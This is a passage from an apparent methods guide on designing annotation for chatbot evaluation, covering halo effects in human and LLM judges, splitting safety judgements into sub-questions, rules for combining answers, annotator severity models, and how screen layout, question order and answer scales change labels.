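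*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the successor to HelpSteer, shows how hard it can be to tell whether annotators are judging two dimensions separately. At least three annotators rated each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.94, coherence at 0.50, complexity at 0.18 and verbosity at only 0.06, so the annotators clearly weren't giving one overall impression five times. Wang and colleagues argue that modern replies are nearly all coherent, so a reply's helpfulness depends mostly on whether it is correct.

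That is plausible, but the original HelpSteer correctness scale also covered irrelevance and failure to attempt the task, which would lower helpfulness by definition. HelpSteer2 mostly derived its guidelines from HelpSteer's, so some of the correlation may come from the wording of the scales.

There is also a hint of halo in the numbers. Annotators' mistakes and personal quirks limit how strongly ratings on two attributes can correlate, unless the same quirks affect both. Agreement in the final dataset was about 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Averaging three annotators with that level of agreement gives a reliability of about

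3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92.

So even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing, their averages shouldn't correlate much above 0.92 unless the annotators' errors carried over from one to the other. The observed correlation is slightly higher, at 0.94. This calculation is approximate, and an annotator who rates everything harshly would have the same effect as one whose rating of one dimension influences the other (the halo effect).

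Researchers who study exam marking use more complex statistics to separate these explanations. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) defines halo as the correlation that remains among a marker's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for factors such as essay quality and the marker's severity. The raw correlations in that study were mostly due to real differences in writing ability. But the halo estimates depended heavily on how Sunkavalli fitted the model. The same human markers had values between 0.00 and 0.26 in one analysis and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another. It's therefore safer to test for halo by changing the task or the items than to infer it from a correlation.

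### Language models confuse dimensions too

Many developers now use language models as judges alongside or in place of human annotators. These models' ratings can show halo effects too, even though models don't get tired or take a liking to anyone. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) introduced 18 kinds of flaw, each aimed at a particular quality, into 1,000 texts. When they made a text contradict its source, GPT-3.5 lowered its score for non-contradiction by 3.7 points, as it should have. It also lowered its score for grammar by 2.8 points, although the grammar was fine.

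GPT-4 was better at detecting relevant flaws but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped a little, but not consistently.

The problem persists in some newer models. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts when it saw one criterion at a time with its verdicts when it saw up to ten together. Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of individual criteria for medical conversations, but all its verdicts matched on only 36% of the conversations. Small changes add up, since ten verdicts that each had an independent 89% chance of matching would all match only about 31% of the time. Random variation doesn't explain the changes, because the models repeated their own verdicts at least 98% of the time when the criteria stayed the same. The experiment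 shows that the other criteria affect the verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict is right.

Asking about each aspect separately can reduce halo when models mark essays. Sunkavalli tested six cheaper models and found that using a separate request for each aspect cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions in five of the six. Sunkavalli found no convincing evidence that models have a stronger halo than trained human markers. On two sets of essays marked by both models and humans, the typical model had a weaker halo than the humans.

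Asking about each dimension in a separate request doesn't make model judges interchangeable with people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent models with and without separate requests. In both conditions, the judges agreed more with each other than with human labels on scales with ordered levels. A developer who checks one model's separate ratings against another's could therefore mistake shared errors for accuracy.

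### Testing whether annotators keep dimensions apart

A designer can start by removing information that a question doesn't need. Annotators don't need to see the user's question to judge whether the medicines reply is easy to read, just as the workers in *RankME* didn't need the data to judge naturalness. This won't work for usefulness, which depends on what the user asked, or for accuracy if the reply makes sense only in context.

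Planted items give a more direct test. Suppose a pharmacist writes four versions of the reply, combining the right or wrong dose limit with confident or hesitant wording, and each annotator sees only one. Accuracy ratings should depend on the dose limit alone. If 90% of annotators catch the wrong limit in the hesitant version but only 60% catch it in the confident one, the confident tone has lowered detection by 30 percentage points. The designer can then change the instructions or let annotators look up the dose, and see whether the gap shrinks. The versions have to differ only in the intended way. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, hesitant replies tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the researchers needed their own error counts.

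The designer can also assign annotators at random to rate the dimensions together or in separate tasks, as *RankME* did. If the correlation between dimensions is lower in the separate tasks, the joint task was probably adding to it. But ratings from different people correlate less than ratings from one person even without a halo effect, so a lower correlation alone doesn't show that the joint task was the cause.

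To check whether a correlation between accuracy and usefulness comes from the annotators or the replies, the designer can use the joint ratings to correlate one annotator's accuracy scores with another's usefulness scores for the same replies. If the two dimensions correlate at 0.8 within each annotator but at 0.4 across annotators, much of the correlation comes from the annotators rather than the replies. This check requires no new labels, but it can't detect a halo effect that all the annotators share, such as a tendency to trust confident prose, so it can supplement planted items but not replace them.

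### Cost, and when to ask for an overall verdict

Separate tasks take longer because each annotator has to read the item again. If reading a chatbot reply takes a minute and answering each question takes 15 seconds, three questions in one task take 105 seconds, whereas three separate tasks take 225. Experiments on hate-speech labelling have found that splitting questions across screens can also change the answers.

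Better agreement, however, means that a project needs fewer annotators. If the RankME figures for naturalness describe the ratings of individual workers, averages with a reliability of 0.7 would require 19 workers per text when they rate everything together, but four when they rate naturalness separately. Separation reduced agreement for informativeness on the six-point scale, so the extra time would be wasted there. A sensible compromise is to run a small comparison first and give a separate task only to the dimensions that benefit. The extra cost is smaller for model judges. Rao and Callison-Burch note that asking about each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost by a much smaller factor.

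An overall verdict is still worth collecting in some cases. If a developer wants to learn how users weigh usefulness against safety, only their overall choices will show it. Overall choices can also reflect qualities the designer didn't think to ask about. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) had people choose between replies tailored to particular users. Their choices had little correlation with a reward model's scores on HelpSteer2's five attributes, which suggests that those attributes miss much of what makes a reply suit a particular person.

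For general-purpose replies, the five attributes seem to cover more. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected annotators' written reasons for preferring one reply to another and used a language model to sort them. About 90% of the reasons mentioned something close to the five attributes, and only 5.9% mentioned style, such as politeness. But the guidelines had told annotators to focus on substance. People also can't report an influence they haven't noticed, so few of the crowdworkers who trusted confident texts would have given confidence as their reason.

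When a project needs both separate ratings and an overall verdict, the designer can give the overall question to a different group of annotators, as Hosking and colleagues did, so that neither set of answers influences the other. The designer can then check how well the separate ratings predict the overall verdicts. If people reject many replies that score well on accuracy, usefulness and safety, the questionnaire is probably missing a dimension, and the designer should ask some of those people why they rejected them.

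## Breaking a judgement into sub-questions and recombining the answers

Annotators who rate safety separately from accuracy and usefulness still face a hard question. To answer "Could a user who followed the reply come to harm?", they must think of every way a reply about two medicines might hurt someone and then decide how much risk is too much. A designer can do some of this thinking in advance by replacing the question with narrower sub-questions and a rule for combining the answers.

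### Turning "safe" into five questions

The designer starts by listing what the judgement depends on. For the medicines reply, they could ask a few pharmacists to read real replies and explain why they would call each one safe or unsafe. Suppose the pharmacists object to replies that get the interaction wrong, recommend too much, leave out the daily limit, fail to warn people with kidney disease, fail to warn pregnant women, or tell the user not to bother a doctor.

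Each reason then has to become a question that an annotator can answer from the item. Answering "Is the dose dangerous?" takes medical knowledge, but anyone can check whether a dose is above the limit on a reference sheet that the pharmacists prepared. *XIFBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, uses questions of this kind, such as "Is each section limited to 2 sentences?" GPT-4o extracted the questions, and two annotators checked a sample of them, partly to confirm that the instructions contained each requirement.

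Next, the designer removes overlaps. Kidney disease and pregnancy are both reasons to ask a pharmacist first, so one question can cover them. Otherwise a reply with no such warning would lose marks twice for the same omission. That leaves five questions:

1. Does the reply contradict the reference sheet about whether people can take the two medicines together?
2. Does it give a dose above the sheet's limit for either medicine?
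3. Does it leave out the daily limit for either medicine?
4. Does it leave out any group on the sheet's list of people who should ask a pharmacist first?
5. Does it discourage the user from asking a pharmacist or doctor?

The last step is to combine the answers using a rule. Here, a reply is unsafe if the answer to question 1, 2 or 5 is yes, or if the answers to 3 and 4 are both yes. The reply that correctly called the combination safe, but gave no dose limit and no advice on who should check first, gets a yes on 3 and 4, so it is rated unsafe. If it had left out only the dose limit, it would be rated safe. A designer who finds that unacceptable should change the rule before collecting any answers.

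Someone who chooses the rule for combining answers after seeing them can pick whichever rule gives the result they hoped for. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated research ideas, compared overall verdicts with verdicts calculated from separate scores. Adding up all the scores with equal weights matched the overall verdict in 80.6% of 180 judgements, while using only the top three dimensions matched it in 94.4%.

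The pharmacists can also check the finished list. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends a method that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, in which a panel of experts says whether each question is essential. If n of N experts say yes, the question scores

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

so nine out of ten gives 0.8 and an even split gives 0. This identifies questions to drop, but it can't reveal a missing one, because the experts only rate what is already on the list.

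### Whether narrower questions improve agreement

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea while building a chatbot called Sparrow (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked annotators about each one separately. To compare this with a single broad question, they collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Two annotators judged each conversation against every specific harm rule and against a general rule not to make harmful statements.

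The researchers merged the answers about specific harm rules into one label for whether the chatbot had broken any of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for this merged label and 0.37 for the general rule. The 95% confidence intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, although 0.53 is still below the usual thresholds for reliable labels.

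The answers about individual rules also seemed to train a better classifier. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, a classifier that considered each rule separately scored the rule-breaking one higher 85% of the time, against 77% for a classifier trained only on whether any rule was broken. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. But the two classifiers also differed in design, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

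Researchers who evaluate summaries have split judgements much more finely. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged whether 120 long summaries of stories and biomedical articles were faithful to the originals. They either rated a whole summary or marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the clause answers into a score. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators averaged 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores. *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024) also found a narrower spread when people scored summaries piece by piece.

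Some of that improvement occurs because an average of many yes/no answers varies less than a single rating. The improvement is still useful, but it requires many more judgements. Krishna and colleagues found that annotators could judge a random half of the clauses and still produce nearly the same ranking of summaries, though the spread between annotators rose by 30–40%. Both summary studies found that whole-summary ratings ranked the systems in the same order as the finer method, so a developer who only wants to know which system is best may not need the extra work.

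Agreement can also rise because the sub-questions measure something narrower. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke human-written reference summaries into single facts and had crowdworkers mark which facts appeared in each computer-written summary. Agreement (alpha) was about 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections. But the crowdworkers didn't have to judge which facts mattered, because the researchers had already decided that. A summary got no credit for including an important fact that was missing from the reference. When other annotators judged summaries without a reference, their scores had almost no correlation with the reference-based ones, and these annotators tended to favour longer summaries.

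Some checklists produce high agreement. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes/no criteria and agreed on 94.5% of 200 judgements (kappa 0.82). But in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people marking students' written answers often agreed more on overall quality than on individual criteria. Agreement was at least tentatively acceptable for 32 of 72 criteria in medicine and only 5 of 31 in economics. Exam answers with a clear marking scheme are probably easier to split into yes/no facts than essays.

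Experts don't always agree either. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark, grades medical chatbots against criteria that physicians wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a reply met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all judgements were "met", two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases, so chance-corrected agreement was roughly 0.36.

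More context might have helped the physicians agree. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but on only 13.4% where the medical evidence was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. For the medicines reply, telling annotators the user's age and whether the user has kidney disease may therefore help more than rewording the questions. Borgohain and Mariathas caution that the distinction between these kinds of cases explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

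Splitting a judgement into separate criteria can reduce agreement with human scores when AI models do the judging. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) tested this on an instruction-following task. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.536 when it gave one overall score, but 0.167 when it scored separate criteria. The paper suggests that the method of combining the scores may partly explain the difference. Clearer wording may not help. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting contested parts of the criteria made model judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people.

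### Any violation, a weighted sum or a threshold

The simplest way to combine the answers is to fail an item if it has any violation, as Glaese and colleagues did when merging their specific harm rules. This method suits problems that nothing else in the reply can make up for, such as recommending an overdose.

A weighted sum lets strengths compensate for weaknesses. HealthBench gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can lose points for one mistake and regain them on other criteria. That makes sense for usefulness, where a clear explanation can make up for a missing detail. For safety, the designer would have to make the penalty for a dangerous dose so large that points from other criteria could not cancel it.

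*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, adds a threshold by giving no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten of the 30 criteria for its case. A poor reply therefore can't score by meeting a few easy criteria, but a reply could still meet ten minor criteria and miss the one about overdoses.

The choice of rule also determines how much annotators' mistakes matter. Suppose an annotator answers each of five sub-questions correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all five answers are correct is

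0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

and with ten questions it falls to about 0.60. To get all five right 95% of the time, the annotator would need to be about 99% accurate on each.

If a yes to any question fails a reply, an annotator would wrongly fail 23% of replies that have none of the five problems. They would also fail about 96% of replies with exactly one problem, because such a reply passes only if the annotator misses the problem and raises no false alarm on the other four questions. The rule for the medicines reply is less strict, since a mistaken yes to question 3 or 4 alone doesn't fail the reply, so an annotator using it would pass about 86% of problem-free replies.

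With three annotators, it's better to take a majority vote on each question before combining the answers. The majority answer to each question would then be right about 99.3% of the time, and all five would be right about 96% of the time. Combining each annotator's answers into a verdict first, and then taking the majority, would pass a problem-free reply only about 87% of the time under the any-violation rule.

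Real mistakes are rarely independent. A distracted annotator may get several questions wrong at once, in which case 77% is too low for the other replies. And if a question misleads all three annotators in the same way, voting won't correct the mistake.

### Decision trees and the cost of saying yes

In a decision tree, the answer to one question determines what the annotator sees next. For instance, the designer could ask whether the reply mentions a dose and, only if the annotator says yes, whether that dose is too high. This saves time, but an annotator who overlooks the dose never reaches the second question.

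Annotators therefore need to be able to agree on the first question. *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (2022) took existing labels for three elements of a narrative and calculated agreement for 127 possible two-level trees. Separating texts with none of the elements from all the others gave a kappa of 0.70, and annotators who agreed at that level had an average kappa of 0.83 on the individual elements. A poorly chosen first split gave a kappa of only 0.35. A designer could run the same calculation on pilot labels before building the tree.

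Trees can also organise a long list of labels. *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations* (Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang, 2023) compared six ways of labelling the concerns in 200 passages from anti-vaccination websites. The 24 labels consisted of five broad categories, such as "Health risks", and 19 narrower ones beneath them. Each design had the same budget and produced three sets of labels, which the researchers compared with their own. In the results below, precision is the share of workers' labels that were correct, recall is the share of correct labels that workers found, and F1 combines the two.

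| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker picks categories, then others label the chosen branches | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One worker sees the whole hierarchy | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Each worker gets a group of related labels | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Each worker gets one category and its branch | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| One worker sees a flat list | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Each worker gets a random group of labels | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

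Grouping related labels worked much better than grouping them at random, perhaps because seeing similar labels together helps workers understand the differences. Filtering by category first also helped. Without filtering, only 3% of the narrower labels applied to the passages workers saw, compared with 13% after filtering. On passages labelled under both designs, F1 on the narrower labels rose from 0.50 to 0.57, mainly because workers applied fewer wrong labels.

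The designs mattered less after a majority vote. Showing workers the whole hierarchy then did best, with an F1 of 0.70. The researchers ran the designs one after another with different workers, and only seven workers labelled with the whole hierarchy on one screen, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The researchers themselves initially disagreed on 45% of the passages.

A tree also gives annotators a reason to answer dishonestly. Eckman and colleagues describe what survey researchers call motivated misreporting, in which some respondents learn to say "no" because a "yes" leads to follow-up questions. Suppose a "yes" to "Does the reply have a safety problem?" opens three follow-ups that take 15 seconds each. An annotator paid per item who sees 50 unsafe replies could save more than half an hour by labelling them all safe. The resulting labels would make the chatbot look safer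 than it is.

It's unclear how common this is in labelling. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people who had to type in a correction marked slightly fewer figures as wrong, which fits the pattern. But in course material from 2026, Eckman and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether labels have the same problems as survey answers. There was no clear sign of it in the vaccine study, where workers who saw the whole hierarchy had to tick a category before they could use the boxes beneath it, yet found about as many correct labels as workers with a flat list.

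Designers can remove the incentive by giving the follow-ups to different annotators, as the best-performing individual design in the vaccine study did. They could also ask all the main questions before showing any follow-ups, or make "no" take as long as "yes" by requiring a short reason for it.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient annotators

The rules so far treat every annotator's "yes" as meaning the same thing. In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) instead estimated how strict each annotator was. They used a Rasch model, a type of statistical model also used to score exams.

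They split hate speech into several questions about a comment, covering matters such as whether it dehumanises a group or supports violence, most with a range of ordered answers. The model describes the probability p that an annotator chooses answer k rather than the one just below it:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is the question's difficulty, meaning how hateful a comment has to be before people tend to choose the higher answers. For example, a comment needs a higher θ to get a "yes" on supporting genocide than on being disrespectful. The annotator's severity, α, is their reluctance to choose the higher answers, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer k.

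The same model would work for the medicines replies. With a yes/no question, and τ set to zero, it becomes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ − α)))

Suppose a reply has a danger level θ of 1 and the question has a difficulty δ of 0. An annotator with α = −1 says yes 88% of the time, while one with α = 1 says yes 50% of the time. They would disagree on half of such replies even if neither was careless. The model estimates θ, δ and α together from everyone's answers, and the designer uses θ as the reply's score.

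This works only if annotators label some of the same items. Otherwise, the model can't distinguish a lenient annotator from one who was given mild comments. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, about 10,000 crowdworkers labelled 50,000 comments. Each person rated 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, and each ordinary comment was assigned to four people. The researchers argue that with this approach, annotators don't need to agree with each other as long as each one is consistent.

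The adjustment is most useful when some annotators are stricter than others on everything. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking AI answers to veterinary questions, used a Rasch-type model because annotators differed systematically in how harmful they judged claims to be (alpha was 0.451). The adjustment would do little for HealthBench, where Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Most of the variation came from how particular physicians judged particular cases, which a single severity figure for each physician can't capture.

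Severity may not be an error at all. If members of a targeted group consistently rate a slur as more hateful than other annotators do, the model removes part of that difference. That may suit prescriptive labels, but it discards information that descriptive labels are meant to record. The designer also has to decide how high θ must be before a comment counts as hate speech or a reply counts as unsafe.

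### What the list leaves out

Annotators can misunderstand part of a reply if they don't see the rest. "Take up to eight tablets a day" may match the reference sheet but be wrong if an earlier sentence recommended double-strength tablets. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, nearly all the annotators interviewed said they had to read the entire source document before judging individual clauses. Highlighting the relevant sentences didn't improve their accuracy, which was 93% without highlights and 92% with them. Annotators should therefore see the whole reply alongside each sub-question, even though this takes longer. Long lists of sub-questions are also tiring, and Glaese and colleagues limited annotators to five rules per conversation when checking conversations against the full set.

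A reply can also do well on every sub-question and still be poor overall. *RPC-Bench* (2026) gives the example of an answer that should make five points but makes four of them three times each. The answer contains nothing false and covers 80% of the content, so separate scores for correctness and completeness would not reflect how repetitive it is. A medicines reply might include all the warnings but hide them among pages of chemistry.

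The five safety questions don't cover every danger. A reply could pass all of them and still suggest taking the tablets with wine. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations, about 3%, contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information.

One remedy is to end with an overall question, such as "Is there any other way this reply could harm the user? If so, how?" The Sparrow result suggests that this would catch some problems, but that result came from people who were trying to provoke harm. Annotators who have just worked through five questions may be less alert. They also can't report a danger they don't know about, such as an interaction missing from the reference sheet.

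Because annotators agreed less about general harm than about the specific rules, a "yes" to the overall question shouldn't automatically fail a reply. The designer can send the reply to a pharmacist instead, and add a sub-question if the same reason for a "yes" keeps coming up. The designer can test the overall question by planting replies that contain dangers the sub-questions don't cover. If annotators notice the danger in only two of ten planted replies, the designer can't rely on the overall question to catch dangers that the sub-questions miss.

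## Choosing screens, question order and answer scales

The designer of the medicines questionnaire now has five safety sub-questions, and probably others about accuracy and usefulness. They could put every question on one screen, give each its own screen, or have annotators answer one question for all the replies before starting the next. They also have to choose the order of the questions and replies, and whether annotators tick boxes, answer yes or no, or move a slider. These choices can change the share of items that get a given label by several percentage points.

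### One screen or several

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested five layouts on the same 3,000 tweets. They recruited 917 US crowdworkers through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one layout. Everyone read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

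| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen per tweet: tick either label, both or "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

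The single screen produced the lowest rates of both labels. In a dataset of 10,000 tweets, the gap between the lowest and highest rates would be 740 offensive-language labels and 670 hate-speech labels.

Survey research offers one explanation. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which people given a "select all that apply" list did not read all the options. Separate yes/no questions make people consider each option, but they also encourage acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question. Annotators using the single screen may therefore have missed some offensive tweets, or those using separate screens may have sometimes answered yes without thinking.

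Kern and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The hate-speech button came first, so some annotators may have ticked it and stopped. Alternatively, seeing both labels together may have made annotators focus too much on the difference between them. The researchers regret not testing a version with the buttons reversed, which would have shown how much the order mattered.

Fatigue may also explain part of the results. In the last two layouts, annotators went through all their tweets twice, and each label was less common when it came in the second pass. The rate fell from 59.0% to 54.4% for offensive language and from 33.5% to 31.8% for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect boredom and tiredness but did not test for them. Ordinary swearing may also have seemed mild to people who had just spent 50 screens looking for hate speech.

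The experiment showed that the layout changed the labels, but not which layout gave the best labels, because there was no true answer to compare them with.

### How the layout affected trained models

Kern and colleagues then used each layout's labels for 2,250 of the tweets to train classifiers based on BERT, a small language model. They tested the classifiers on the other 750 tweets, using the labels from all five layouts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative labels that a model predicts correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

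For offensive language, models trained on single-screen labels scored 0.772, while those trained on labels from the other layouts scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, the single-screen score of 0.690 fell within the range of the other layouts, 0.681 to 0.704.

Four-fifths of the test labels came from the other layouts, which may have put the single-screen models at a disadvantage. But those models also scored lowest on offensive language when the test labels came only from the single screen, so the single-screen labels seem to have been harder to learn from. That doesn't make them less valid, since labels that simply tracked swear words would be very easy to learn.

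The layout also changed which tweets the models flagged. For offensive language, models trained on labels from different multi-screen layouts agreed closely with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.90), but less with models trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75). Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts in the same project, so that neither the training data nor the test data depends on just one.

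### When one answer determines the next question

An earlier experiment found a larger effect of question order. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 1,007 Prolific annotators label the same 20 tweets. Annotators who chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" in a single question labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. With separate questions, the share was 46.6% when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when the offensive language question came first.

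Besides the order of the questions, the rule for showing the second one also differed. Annotators who started with hate speech saw it only if they answered no, and those who started with offensive language saw it only if they answered yes. Motivated misreporting would therefore raise the rate of hate-speech labels in the first group and lower it in the second, which matches the results. Annotators who thought a tweet was hateful but not "offensive" would also have lowered the rate in the second group, because they never reached the question about hate.

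In the 2023 experiment, every annotator answered both questions, whatever their answer to the first. When the two questions about a tweet came one after the other, asking about hate speech first raised the rate of hate speech labels by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the studies used different sets of tweets, but the smaller effect is a reason to ask every annotator every question where the budget allows.

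### How earlier items change later labels

The order of the items also affects the labels. In the 20-tweet study, annotators labelled a group of moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time when they had first seen milder tweets, but only 33% of the time when they had first seen harsher ones. Eckman, Beck and colleagues report this result in their presentation *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*.

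Psychologists use the term "contrast effect" for when people judge an item as more different from what they have just seen than they otherwise would. For example, an annotator who has just read ten replies recommending overdoses may regard a missing dose limit as trivial. The opposite is an assimilation effect, where people judge an item as more similar to the previous one than they otherwise would.

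*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reanalysed existing datasets to see whether an annotator's previous answer helped to predict the next one, after accounting for expert labels or the average score from many workers. It found that the previous answer could make a similar next answer either more or less likely.

In two tasks with two possible answers, annotators tended to avoid giving the same answer twice in a row. The effect was stronger when they judged which of two events happened first. Among annotators who were at least 60% accurate, the coefficient on the previous answer was −0.567, so an answer that would otherwise have had a 50% chance had only a 36% chance if the annotator had just given it. This may be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even a short run of answers to be evenly mixed.

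Workers who rated translation quality on a 100-point slider instead moved their scores towards the previous one. The effect was small among reliable workers and shrank by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of a 100-item batch, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at the start. The tasks differed in more than their answer forms, so the slider may not have caused this shift towards the previous score. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator who scored texts on a scale reported the opposite, a tendency to give lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts.

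Adding annotators doesn't remove order effects if they all see the items in the same order. In the translation data, one worker's scores averaged 0.18 standard deviations lower after a poorly rated translation than after a highly rated one. Averaging 15 workers who had all seen the same sequence only reduced the gap to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a separate random order. Each person's labels will still depend on what came before, but the effects will tend to cancel out across people.

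### Changes over a long session

Annotators' behaviour can also change as they work, regardless of which items they have just seen. *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck's (2025) dissertation, summarises a 2024 follow-up, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, in which annotators became significantly less likely to label a tweet as hateful or offensive as the task went on, although the effect was small. Eckman and colleagues note that they could not determine why from this set-up. Annotators might have been tired or become used to offensive language.

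*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for annotator fatigue by measuring runs of identical labels. For three annotators, the average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

Longer runs of the same label can also occur without fatigue. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels. If one label then rises to 60% of the items and the other two fall to 20% each, the average run grows to about 1.8. A designer who uses run length as a warning sign should therefore check whether the mix of items has changed.

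Random order also helps when an annotator's labelling changes over time, because the change then affects all types of item about equally. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one annotator labelled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. Because the order was random, a change like this distorts the overall rate more than it distorts comparisons between groups of items.

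Random order is harder to combine with active learning, in which a model repeatedly picks the items whose labels would help it most. One compromise is to have the model pick items in batches of a few hundred, then shuffle each batch separately for each annotator. Shuffling doesn't help if the model picks mostly extreme items, which could shift every annotator's standard at once.

### What each form of answer records

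For each question, the designer also has to choose how annotators will answer.

| Answer form | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Which side of a line the item is on | How far it is from the line |
| Labelled scale, such as 1 to 5 | A rough degree, described in words | Differences within each step |
| Continuous scale, such as a 0–100 slider | Fine differences | A shared meaning for each number |
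| Choice between two | Which item is better | Whether either is good |
| Best and worst of four | Five of the six possible comparisons | The order of the middle two, and whether any is good |
| Tie option | That the annotator sees no difference | A slight preference they might have given if forced |
| "Cannot tell" | That the annotator lacks knowledge or information | A label, unless someone else supplies one |

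The same uncertainty affects answers differently depending on the answer format. Suppose an annotator's sense of how dangerous a reply is, from 0 to 100, varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 10. A borderline reply averages 55 and a clearly dangerous one averages 95. If the annotator answers yes to anything above 50, two answers about the borderline reply will conflict 43% of the time, but two answers about the dangerous one almost never will.

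If the annotator scored the borderline reply twice on a five-point scale with equal steps, the two scores would differ 51% of the time, nearly always by one point. For the dangerous reply, they would differ 12% of the time. On a slider, almost any two answers would differ, typically by about 11 points. Raw agreement is therefore a poor way to choose between answer formats.

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their ratings when asked again, even after a short interval. People were more consistent about things they found very good or very bad than about things in between. Those users were rating their own tastes, so annotators applying a written rule may be more consistent.

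Elangovan and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more consistent when choosing between two options than when giving ratings, but this won't hold for every dimension. *RankME* and the summarisation study described earlier found that relative judgements worked better than ordinary scales for some qualities and worse for others. A choice between two replies about medicines also doesn't show whether both are dangerous, so a safety question needs a yes/no answer or a scale even when the developer is collecting preference labels.

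Best-worst choice gets more comparisons from each screen. In *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (2022), language learners and teachers saw four expressions and picked the easiest and the hardest to understand. These two choices order five of the six possible pairs. The five comparisons aren't independent, though, because one careless choice of "easiest" can make up to three of them wrong.

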